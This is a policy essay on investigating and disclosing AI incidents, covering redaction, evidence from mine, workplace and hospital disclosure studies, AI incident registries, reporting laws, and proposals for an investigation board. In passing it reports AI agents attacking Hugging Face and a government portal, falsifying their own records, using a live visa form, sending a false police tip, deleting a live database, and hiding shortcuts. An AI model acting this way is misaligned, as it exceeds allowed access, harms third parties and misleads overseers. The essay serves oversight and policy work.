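### Could a published report teach the next model to misbehave?

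Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published transcript of an AI deceiving its testers may end up in a later model's training data and could make that model more likely to deceive its testers too. Aviation investigators don't have this problem, because reading about a crash doesn't make pilots more likely to repeat it.

There is evidence that published accounts of AI misbehavior can affect models trained on them. In 2025 Anthropic reported that an early version of its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes brought up details of a fictional company from Anthropic's experiments on deceptive AI. Anthropic traced this to its published transcripts of the experiments, which had entered the training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) tested the idea more directly by training small models on different mixtures of text. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made the models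 misbehave more.

The same study is also a reason not to worry too much. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, so developers can counteract bad examples without hiding them. Later training weakened the effects of both good and bad examples but didn't eliminate them. The researchers also added far more documents than a few incident reports would contribute. News articles and forum posts will discuss a major incident anyway, so withholding the transcripts keeps only part of the story out of the training data.

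Developers can also filter their own training data. Publishers of sensitive test material often include a canary string, a unique piece of text that makes copies easy to find and remove. Filtering this way depends on every developer doing it, and it fails if someone copies the transcript without the string.

Details of tests and monitoring deserve more caution than narrative accounts. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident got their mistaken idea of the scorer from the public paper on ExploitGym. A later model could pick up the same kind of information in training. A developer can replace a test after publishing its answers, which costs money but does little harm. If a report would reveal a weakness in a monitoring system still in use, the developer should fix the weakness before publishing that part.

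### Ways to keep redactions honest

A delay works best when a repair will remove the danger. It needn't apply to the whole report. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, but thinks a narrower initial inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner. Outsiders should also know when the delay will end. Since July 2025, Project Zero has made an announcement within about a week of reporting a flaw, naming the product and the disclosure deadline but giving no technical details. An AI developer could similarly announce when it will publish the withheld part of a report, and would then have to explain itself if it missed the date.

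Some information stays dangerous or valuable for so long that delaying publication doesn't help much. In those cases, an outside reviewer can check whether the company's reasons for withholding it are genuine. METR (2026) did a version of this in March, when it read Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and covered the redactions in its review. But a reviewer who checks only the redactions can miss evidence that the company never put in the report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* of Anthropic's February risk report, METR found no redactions that the company had asked it to comment on. But the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR hadn't reviewed whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

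The reviewer may also lack the power to change anything. The Next Web describes an incident that Anthropic redacted from one of its risk reports. Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviewed the incident and concluded that it was important and that the company could publish it in some form. That Claude favoured disclosure is more striking because a model trained by the company is hardly an independent reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission, can demand an outside audit of these reports but hasn't done so.

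Redaction statements take little effort to write, and METR's have varied enough to be informative. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* said that, except where noted, none of the four participating companies had removed anything important to its conclusions. OpenAI's redactions to the Hugging Face report came with a similar assurance. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but had made no redactions. By comparison, the November statement was a clear warning. METR could give it only because its terms included the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction powers and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

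Such a statement is more useful when it describes the cuts. METR's Sato listed what the group had removed from its evaluation of GPT-5, including details of an "assurance checklist" and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said none of it had affected the conclusions. Investigators could also give the reason for each cut, so that readers know whether a company removed a passage to protect an unrepaired system or to protect its business.

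A sealed technical annex preserves the evidence. The public gets a readable report, while a regulator or an approved evaluator gets the logs, transcripts and exact test details. Experts with access can then check the evidence and dispute the investigators' findings, which they couldn't do with a redaction statement alone. The developer could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the annex, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would show whether anyone changed them later.

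The annex has to stay sealed, however. Pustozerova and colleagues report experts' concerns about data leaks and attacks on the reporting systems. A full record of an AI agent can include its permissions, its memory and the private data it could reach, so a regulator that collected annexes from every developer would hold data that attackers would want to steal. The regulator could reduce this risk by requiring developers to preserve most records themselves and reading them on site. Instructions for causing mass harm may not belong in an annex if investigators can explain the failure without them.

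## Does public disclosure make organisations safer?

The main practical argument for publishing findings is that it prevents further failures. Economists have tested related claims on mines, factories and hospitals, and the results are fairly encouraging, with one serious exception. But these studies are only indirect evidence, because they all look at the publication of violations, ratings or scores rather than an investigation's findings about why something failed.

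Disclosure could improve safety in several ways. Other organisations could read about a failure and copy the fix. Customers, investors or workers could react against an unsafe organisation. Regulators could learn of a problem and act. Managers who expect the public to hear about any failure could make improvements in advance. These readers need different amounts of detail, since an investor may need only a number but an engineer copying a fix needs to know the cause in some detail.

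### Safety records in mining companies' financial reports

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a mine safety rule to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about finance. The rule required companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. They had to list serious citations, which are inspectors' formal notices of violations, and report within four business days when an inspector found an imminent danger.

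The government's mine inspectorate already posted this information on its website, usually within a day of an inspection. In *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) could therefore test whether it helps to put public information where more people will see it. They compared SEC-registered companies' mines with other mines, before and after the rule, using data from 2002 to 2013. They controlled for anything that affected all mines in a given year and for lasting differences between individual mines.

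Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% at the registered companies' mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by about 13%. Christensen and colleagues counted only injuries that caused death, permanent disability or at least a week off work, because companies are more likely to report those. But coal output per hour worked also fell by about 7%, which they estimate raised labour costs by 0.9% of revenue.

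Investors seem to be part of the explanation. A company's share price fell by 0.4% on average in the two days after it reported an imminent danger, and by 2% after its first such report. Before the rule, when the news appeared only on the inspectorate's website, prices barely moved. Mutual funds also cut their holdings, especially funds that promised socially responsible investment. The 0.4% fall is only weakly significant, though, and about three quarters of the companies never filed such a report. Many managers may have improved safety to avoid filing one.

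The main doubt is whether registered and private companies would have reacted differently to the disaster even without the rule. Christensen and colleagues found that the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand and had responded alike to a 2006 safety law, which followed an earlier mining disaster and applied to every mine. Inspectors might have been more lenient with companies that had to publish their citations, but minor citations, which companies didn't have to publish, fell too. These checks make the result fairly convincing.

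### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects American workplaces. In May 2009 it told its regional offices to issue a press release when the penalties from an inspection reached a threshold of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. It didn't announce the threshold publicly. Where the threshold was $40,000, a factory with a $41,000 penalty was probably about as dangerous as one with a $39,000 penalty, but it was much more likely to appear in the local newspaper.

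In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2017) used that accident of policy to study workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres, counting the violations that inspectors found there over the next three years.

The regional offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Inspectors found 0.45 fewer violations per inspection near a workplace just above the threshold than near one just below it. If the press releases caused the whole difference, each one reduced violations by about 1.7 per inspection (0.45 divided by 0.26), a 73% fall from the average of 2.36 among neighbours of workplaces just below the threshold.

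Accidents also fell. Near workplaces just above the threshold, OSHA opened 47% fewer inspections in response to a death or multiple hospitalisations. Such accidents are rare, so this estimate is less certain. Johnson (2020) estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The 2017 draft of the study conservatively put the number at 40 or more, so the figure depends heavily on the method of calculation.

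Johnson could measure compliance only where OSHA inspected, and a press release might change which workplaces get inspected, for example by prompting complaints. He therefore repeated the analysis using only inspections OSHA had planned in advance, and the results were almost the same.

Publicity seems to have worked by reaching workers. Compliance improved only in areas with strong unions, where employees could use bad publicity to demand safer conditions. Customers may matter too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy gives the example of a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations.

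Johnson also found that, among the neighbours, the kinds of violation named in the press release fell no more than other kinds. They should have fallen most if managers had been copying fixes or guessing what OSHA would look for next. The result suggests that managers feared exposure and improved safety generally. It does not support the idea that organisations learn from each other's published failures.

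But employers had little to learn from these OSHA press releases. They described breaches such as missing guardrails, and any employer could already look up the rules. Other AI developers couldn't have looked up what METR reported about the message board in the Hugging Face case, so they might well copy a fix for it even if factory managers ignored the details of the press releases.

Public exposure can reduce pollution even when it reveals very little information. Ohio required facilities to put visible signs at every point where they discharged water pollution. According to *Does mandatory labeling of outfall points influence pollution and compliance?*, violations fell by about a third and total discharges by about 8%, compared with what would otherwise have happened. The signs didn't show facilities how to pollute less, so the improvement probably came from knowing that passers-by could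 see who was polluting.

### Naming companies whose AI performed badly

An early example from AI is Gender Shades, a 2018 audit that measured how often commercial face-analysis software misclassified people's gender in photographs. It named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, and reported that their products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

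*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the products. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The paper also tested products from two companies that the first audit hadn't named. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.4%, and that of Kairos, a smaller company, was 22.5%.

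This is weaker evidence than the mine or workplace studies. It covers only five companies, and without earlier measurements for Amazon and Kairos we can't tell whether they had improved more slowly or had started out worse. The second test also used the same photographs as the first, so the companies may have improved more on those faces than on others. Still, all three named companies made large improvements quickly, and the publicity very likely contributed.

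The results for Amazon and Kairos are somewhat at odds with Johnson's finding that neighbouring workplaces improve too. One possible reason is that those workplaces faced the same OSHA inspectors and could expect a similar press release, while Amazon had less reason to expect an audit by a university researcher. Publishing one company's failure may do little to worry others unless they think they could be investigated next.

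### How public ratings can backfire

Heart surgery is the exception to these encouraging results. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass operations in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see signs of risk that databases do not record. A surgeon could therefore lower their published death rate by turning away the patients most likely to die.

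Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, used the records of elderly patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994 to test whether surgeons were avoiding sick patients. They compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states. They also compared bypass patients, whom surgeons can usually choose, with heart attack patients, whom hospitals have little choice about admitting. Avoidance should have made bypass patients healthier as a group, but not heart attack patients.

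The amount of hospital care that bypass patients had needed in the previous year, a measure of how ill they had been, fell by about 4% to 5% relative to other states. There was no such fall among heart attack patients.

The effects on health depended on how sick patients already were. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital during the previous year, the share readmitted with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and the share who had another heart attack rose by about half a point. Deaths in this group rose significantly under one assumption about when the ratings took effect, but not under another. Healthier patients had more bypass operations and benefited slightly. Hospital spending rose for both groups. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the ratings had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

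Earlier studies of New York had credited the ratings with large improvements in care. Those studies looked only at patients who had the operation, so a surgeon who refused the riskiest cases would have appeared to be saving lives. But one benefit of the ratings was that very ill patients became more likely to reach teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues used as a rough sign of quality. The researchers couldn't follow patients long enough to learn whether poorly rated surgeons eventually improved or stopped operating.

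AI developers could respond to public ratings in a similar way. Suppose a newspaper ranked them by how many incidents they disclosed. A company that searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for failures, as Anthropic did, would probably rank below one that never looked. Developers might also avoid difficult safety tests, just as surgeons avoided difficult patients.

Public scrutiny can also distort records, making them look better without reducing the underlying problem. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2003 study of restaurant hygiene inspections by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie. Once inspectors knew that customers would see the grades, they became more likely to give scores just above the cut-off for a better grade. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* found signs that some American local governments had switched off air-pollution monitors when they expected bad air.

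Companies can also publish so many warnings that the warnings become uninformative. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of cyberattack warnings in American companies' financial filings. Companies that included such a warning used to be more likely to suffer a breach later. After the SEC issued guidance on the subject in 2011, companies began to include the warning whether or not they were especially exposed, so it became less useful for predicting which ones were at risk.

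### Scores are different from findings

| Study | What the public could see | Routes it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Christensen and colleagues | Mines' violations and injuries | Investors react, and managers anticipate exposure |
| Johnson | Workplaces' violations and penalties | Managers anticipate exposure, mainly to workers |
| Ohio signs | Who was discharging pollution | Managers probably anticipate exposure |
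| Raji and Buolamwini | Error rates of face-analysis software | Companies protect their reputations |
| Dranove and colleagues | Death rates after heart surgery | Patients choose better hospitals, but surgeons also choose safer patients |

Publishing findings might work better than publishing scores, because organisations could also learn from the cause of a failure. Narrative reports are also harder to turn into rankings, so developers would have less to gain from avoiding hard cases.

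However, the organisations in these studies mostly couldn't choose what the public saw. Government inspectors wrote the citations, and outside researchers measured the error rates. An AI developer usually investigates itself and decides which questions to answer. A manager has less reason to fear exposure if the company can describe a failure in its own words, as OpenAI did when it credited its security team with discovering the Hugging Face attack. An independent investigator's findings should therefore create more of the pressure that seems to have worked in mines and factories.

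These studies had little chance of detecting whether organisations copy one another, so the strongest support for disclosure working this way in AI is still a single case, in which Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

### What public AI incident records can show

Measuring whether publication makes AI developers safer requires knowing how often their systems fail, including failures that never become public. Johnson could use OSHA's inspection records, but AI researchers mostly have to use databases of incidents that somebody disclosed or a journalist noticed.

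*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading those databases can be. It collects 487 public records of failures and security weaknesses in AI agents, disclosed between 2022 and September 2026, and records how each became public and whether it had harmed anyone. For example, it classifies the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

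| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack seen in real use | 110 | 84% |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 95% |
| Vulnerability reported to the company and then published | 199 | 1% |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3% |

Of the records, 38% involved real harm, but that share is a poor measure of how dangerous agents are. If researchers published another 200 vulnerabilities, two of which had caused real harm, the share would drop to 27% even though no agent had become safer.

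The registry's records are not enough to determine whether giving agents more freedom makes them more dangerous. Among generative AI systems that took the harmful action themselves, 8% of the records for simple assistants involved real harm, against 54% for fully autonomous agents. But most of the records for assistants are vulnerabilities that researchers found before anyone was harmed, while those for autonomous agents include many more real failures. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the whole registry so that each group had the same mix of sources, the figures became 42% and 45%, though some of the groups are too small for that adjustment to be reliable.

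A few prolific publishers can also affect the figures. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in this group of generative systems. Leaving it out raises the share of records with real harm from 24% to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. A developer with an active disclosure programme will likewise appear more often than one that discloses nothing. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for AI agents, which they acknowledge as a conflict of interest, but they mainly conclude that people should read less into their data.

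The registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. In all 1,054 cases of InjecAgent, a widely known test of AI agents, an attacker has hidden instructions in material the agent reads. Kumar and colleagues found 92 public failures that involved no attacker, such as a coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database after instructions not to change anything. A developer that relied on InjecAgent alone wouldn't test for these. One published case can reveal such a gap, even if nobody knows how common the failure is.

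Published findings would help most by showing whether safeguards worked or failed. The public sources for 390 of the registry's 487 records don't include this information, so an engineer can learn from those records that something went wrong but not which safeguard to repair.

### Do AI incidents reach investors?

The mine rule seems to have worked partly through investors, so it matters whether AI incidents appear in financial filings. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with filings the companies involved had made before and after each incident. They sorted both the incidents and the filings into 24 types of risk, such as privacy violations or security flaws, and checked whether each company had warned investors about the type of risk involved in its incident.

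For half of the incidents, the company hadn't warned of that type of risk beforehand and still didn't in its next filing. Filings covered 67% of incidents in which a system malfunctioned or had a security weakness, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves.

The share of AI incidents with no matching warning in the company's filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But many of the warnings are generic. In 88% of cases where a company had already warned of the right type of risk, it left the passage unchanged after the incident or made edits that added nothing about that risk. Investors who read such a filing don't learn that the incident happened.

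These numbers probably make the companies' disclosures look better than they were, because a vague warning of the right type counted as a match. The sample also leaves out companies that weren't registered with the SEC, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and the incident databases omit incidents the press didn't report. The comparison shows what companies disclosed, but it wasn't designed to test whether disclosure made them safer.

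Allmendinger and colleagues describe some companies that changed course. The driverless-car company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. They attribute these changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press rather than to the companies' filings.

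Investors hear so little partly because American companies generally have to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important. A chatbot that harms one user may not matter to the finances of a company as large as Alphabet. Congress did not include that test of importance in the mine rule, so even a huge company that owned a single mine had to list the mine's serious citations. A similar rule for AI would have to specify which incidents companies must disclose, however small the effect on profits.

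## What must AI developers report now, and would an investigation board add anything?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each specified which AI incidents developers must report to officials, but the public sees very little of these reports.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, testing two of these reporting systems. California officials said the attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research group GovAI. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

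### What the current rules require

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who receives it | Duty to analyse causes | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the urgent cases | None | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
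| New York's RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in the urgent cases | None | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | "Critical safety incidents", in a law modelled largely on the other two | 72 hours, or 24 hours in urgent cases | The state's emergency agency and attorney general | Yearly independent audits from 2028, whether or not there is an incident | Audit results, under the law's publication rules |
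| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious harm to people, property or rights, or disruption of critical infrastructure; the European Commission also counts serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days for a first report under the code | AI Office and national authorities | Yes, under the code | Nothing routinely |

In December 2026, only the Californian and European rules are in force. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's audit duties start a year later, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

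The state laws set a high threshold for catastrophic risk. The text published by the New York State Senate defines it as a risk that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. California uses the same figures.

The reports can be very short. Under SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a developer must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York requires the same information. A developer that learns more may amend its report, but neither state requires it to. If these laws had covered the break-ins by Claude models, Anthropic could have filed its July explanation and left it on record after abandoning it in September.

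The EU's code requires much more. According to the Future of Life Institute, a report must cover the chain of events, the model's role in them, the people affected, the corrective actions and the root cause. Developers that have signed the code must also check press coverage, research papers and incident databases for incidents they may have missed. METR's *Frontier AI regulations* notes that the code also covers harmful manipulation of people, which isn't on SB 53's list of risks.

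But the code is voluntary. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that neither the code nor the Commission's guidelines bind companies or courts, although the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. The Act itself requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report, without undue delay, "relevant information" about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. A developer that hadn't signed the code could argue that a break-in that hurt nobody and disrupted nothing important isn't a serious incident.

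### Who can read the reports

California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The copies they send may be redacted, according to CalMatters (2025). Members of the public can also submit reports through the confidential portal that companies use (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*), but a victim who reports an incident can't find out what the developer told the state.

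New York has a similar exemption, which also covers copies its office sends to other government bodies. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois's law as modelled in significant part on the other two, so incident reports there will probably be confidential too. The EU's AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain.

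New York is more demanding about documents that developers have to publish, such as their safety frameworks. A developer may remove trade secrets or security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. State law therefore already requires something close to a redaction statement for these documents, but not for incident reports, which nobody has to publish.

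Congress could replace all three state laws. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* says a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The post warns that if a court struck down the bill's own transparency duties, the ban on state rules could survive. Developers might then have no reporting duty in the United States.

### Why notification isn't enough

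California's view of the Hugging Face attack is defensible. The attack caused no deaths or injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. Deception is the only category that might fit, since METR found that agents had falsified some of their own records. The law excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it, but ExploitGym tested hacking ability, so that exclusion might not apply. The deception would still have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could reasonably have decided that a few small falsified outputs didn't. New York uses the same wording, so its shorter deadline probably wouldn't have produced a report either.

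Even a well-designed notification rule doesn't guarantee an investigation, and an investigation doesn't have to lead to publication. OpenAI could have sent EU authorities a first notice, regular updates and a final analysis of the causes without publishing any of them. The public learned much more only because OpenAI chose to let METR and Redwood investigate and publish.

Deadlines also start too late to help when nobody has noticed the incident. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its agents had breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the country's social services agency, in June. The company learned of the breach in August, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it didn't tell him until 10 September, when it emailed its findings to a general government inbox (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*).

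Anthropic had a similar delay with a less serious incident. One of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained about the wait of roughly two months. Because most of that time passed before Anthropic knew, a 72-hour deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened the wait by at most a few days. A duty to search test records every week might have eliminated most of it.

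GovAI recommends seven changes to the current rules:

1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to establish whose agent was responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports.
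7. Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The case for requiring developers to report near misses is strong if the reports are meant for more than enforcement. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists other uses, such as finding new risks, checking whether safeguards work and estimating risks for insurers. A regulator that hears only about deaths and billion-dollar losses would have almost no data for these uses. But a broad duty could overwhelm the regulator with trivial reports, so developers would need a clear rule about which safeguard failures to report.

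The fourth recommendation addresses the problem of not knowing whose system was involved, which is rare in plane crashes. When Hugging Face announced the attack, for example, the public did not yet know whose agents were responsible. If agents carried a reliable identifier, a victim could contact the right company at once. An agent trying to hide might remove the identifier, so developers would also need to keep good records.

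Specifying which data developers must preserve would help investigators more than a faster deadline. For example, a rule could require a developer to keep the model involved available to investigators but to no one else. METR would have liked investigators to have that access in the Hugging Face case.

### The federal government asks for disclosure

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy didn't load, the model found the real form online and used that. The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

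The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. A few days later, at its first formal meeting, it asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to the federal government. Congress passed no new law to back the demand, so it's unclear what would happen to a company that ignored it.

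The next day, the National Security Agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents.

Their definition of an incident is much broader than the states'. A "super intelligence control incident" happens when an agent, without instructions to do so, does something significant that undermines the operator's limits on its task or people's ability to oversee it. The definition covers such cases even when the effects stay inside the company. The visa applications seem to fit, and the Hugging Face attack clearly does. An attack like EchoLeak probably wouldn't, because the definition excludes cases caused mainly by an outsider's hidden instructions. The practices also define near misses and set up channels for reporting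 them to the three agencies.

They also ask developers to do more than send a notice: keep logs that are hard to tamper with, preserve the evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root causes, write a report, and strengthen controls before restarting the system. Following these steps might have led OpenAI to investigate the July outage more thoroughly before it resumed its cyber tests.

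The practices are close to what GovAI wants, but developers can ignore them. Hoefer also points out that plaintiffs and prosecutors could use a candid report of this kind against them. Some companies will volunteer one anyway, to keep the government's goodwill or to warn other developers, but probably not about their worst failures.

### What happened to the Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried an investigation board for computer failures, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, after Russian hackers entered federal agencies through software made by the company SolarWinds. *Future-proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (Hamin, Herr and colleagues, 2024) describes how it worked. Officials from bodies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency sat alongside seven people from industry, including staff of Google, Verizon and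 the security company Palo Alto Networks. All the members kept their day jobs. The Board couldn't issue subpoenas, so it relied on companies to cooperate.

The Board never investigated SolarWinds, the first incident it was supposed to review. An official at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which housed the Board, said the White House and the department had decided to use its time on a newer flaw in Log4j, free software built into a huge number of programs. Outside commentators suspected instead that a SolarWinds inquiry might have embarrassed the government or been impractical without subpoenas.

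The Log4j report, published in July 2022, was well received. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before it became public. The Board then reviewed Lapsus$, a criminal group that had tricked its way into several large companies. Some experts doubted the review was worthwhile because the industry already knew the group well.

The Board's April 2024 report on Microsoft is the best evidence in the Board's favour. Chinese hackers had broken into Microsoft's email service in 2023 and read the messages of senior American officials. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also got Microsoft to correct its public account of the likely cause. Microsoft had published that account in September 2023 and admitted to the Board two months later that it was inaccurate, but didn't correct it until March 2024, after the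 Board had repeatedly asked about it.

Microsoft's voluntary cooperation shows that a board can sometimes produce a harsh report without subpoenas. But Microsoft sells a lot of software to the federal government, which gave it an unusually good reason to help. A developer with fewer government contracts, or one facing lawsuits, might have refused.

The Microsoft review also led to the Board's first recusals. Heather Adkins of Google stepped aside because Google competes with Microsoft in cloud computing. Her recusal made the review fairer, but it left the Board without a member who understood the technology.

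The reports' effects are hard to measure. The head of the Federal Communications Commission credited the Board when the commission adopted rules against SIM-swapping, in which a criminal takes over someone's phone number. Hamin and colleagues couldn't tell whether later work on the security of free software came from the Log4j report or from the incident itself.

DHS dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, in the first days of President Trump's second term, along with the members of its other advisory committees. The Board had been investigating how Chinese hackers got into American phone companies. Because the Board existed only by executive order, the administration could dismiss its members without Congress.

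### The proposals for a new board

DHS had sent Congress a bill in 2023 to establish the Board in law (CISA's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board*). Congress held a hearing on the Board in January 2024 (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024)) but didn't pass the bill.

Calls for an investigation board resumed after the attacks of 2026. On 8 September, Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported that experts wanted a federal agency to investigate escaped AI agents. Later that month Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act. Markey said the public was "learning critical details piecemeal" and couldn't rely on companies with little reason to disclose their failures.

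| | Cyber Safety Review Board | DHS's 2023 proposal | Markey's 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order | Act of Congress | Act of Congress |
| Subject | Significant cyber incidents | Cyber incidents and vulnerabilities | Attacks by AI agents on federal systems or critical infrastructure, and near misses |
| Members | Part-time officials and industry staff | Up to 20, with a similar mix | Five, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate |
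| Can demand evidence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protection from political control | Little | Board can start a review by a two-thirds vote | Five-year terms, and no more than three members from one party |

Markey's board would have its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It could also examine weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight. It would work separately from regulators and wouldn't assign legal fault, much like the NTSB.

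The bill's scope is narrower than its name suggests. Hugging Face isn't a federal system and may not count as critical infrastructure. The board could perhaps still investigate that attack as a supply-chain problem, because so many developers download models from the site. The visa applications would be easier to include, since the model used a live government website. The bill probably wouldn't cover Google's training error, which taught a model to take shortcuts without mentioning them, because it involved no attack. It probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that gave a user instructions for making a weapon either.

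A bipartisan bill followed in November. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, links it to a series of technology outages, so its supporters seem to be concerned about ordinary failures as well as attacks by AI agents. Lawmakers also proposed safeguards for the government's own AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology companies. Because both parties support this bill, it has a better chance of passing than Markey's.

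A third proposal would put the work inside the executive branch. A bill text from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) would give the Commerce Secretary 90 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, with members chosen by the secretary and by the heads of agencies such as NIST and CISA. The board would be quick to create, but the people choosing its members would work for the president.

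The 2023 DHS text shows in detail how a board could protect the evidence it receives while still publishing. Documents a company hands over voluntarily or at the board's request would get much the same protection as reports under the 2022 law on cyberattacks, while the company's other records would stay open to discovery. Material the board had to subpoena wouldn't get this protection, which would give companies a good reason to cooperate early.

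Prosecutors could use information from a voluntary submission to pursue a suspected crime, as long as they didn't disclose the submission itself. An engineer who made a submission would therefore have less protection than a nurse speaking to HSSIB, England's hospital investigator.

The board's published report, like an NTSB report, would be inadmissible in lawsuits for damages. But the Homeland Security Secretary would receive it first and could share it in full or in part. The proposal also exempts the board from the federal law on open meetings, whereas the NTSB's members debate their draft findings in public.

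### Objections to a board

There may not be enough qualified people to staff a board. Few people understand how the most advanced models behave, and many of them work for the companies a board would investigate. Under the DHS proposal, members from industry couldn't take part in any matter where their employer had a financial interest. In AI, this rule could exclude nearly everyone with recent experience, because every large developer gains when a competitor looks careless.

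The Hugging Face investigation suggests that a board could work with a small staff, since three outside researchers did most of the work in a few weeks. Those researchers relied on AI, so a board would need a budget for it. The board should use a model from a different developer than the one under investigation, so that the evidence isn't summarised by a model that may have been involved in the failure. Hamin and colleagues recommend a mix of full-time and part-time members, which would give the board some current knowledge without making it depend entirely on people with other employers.

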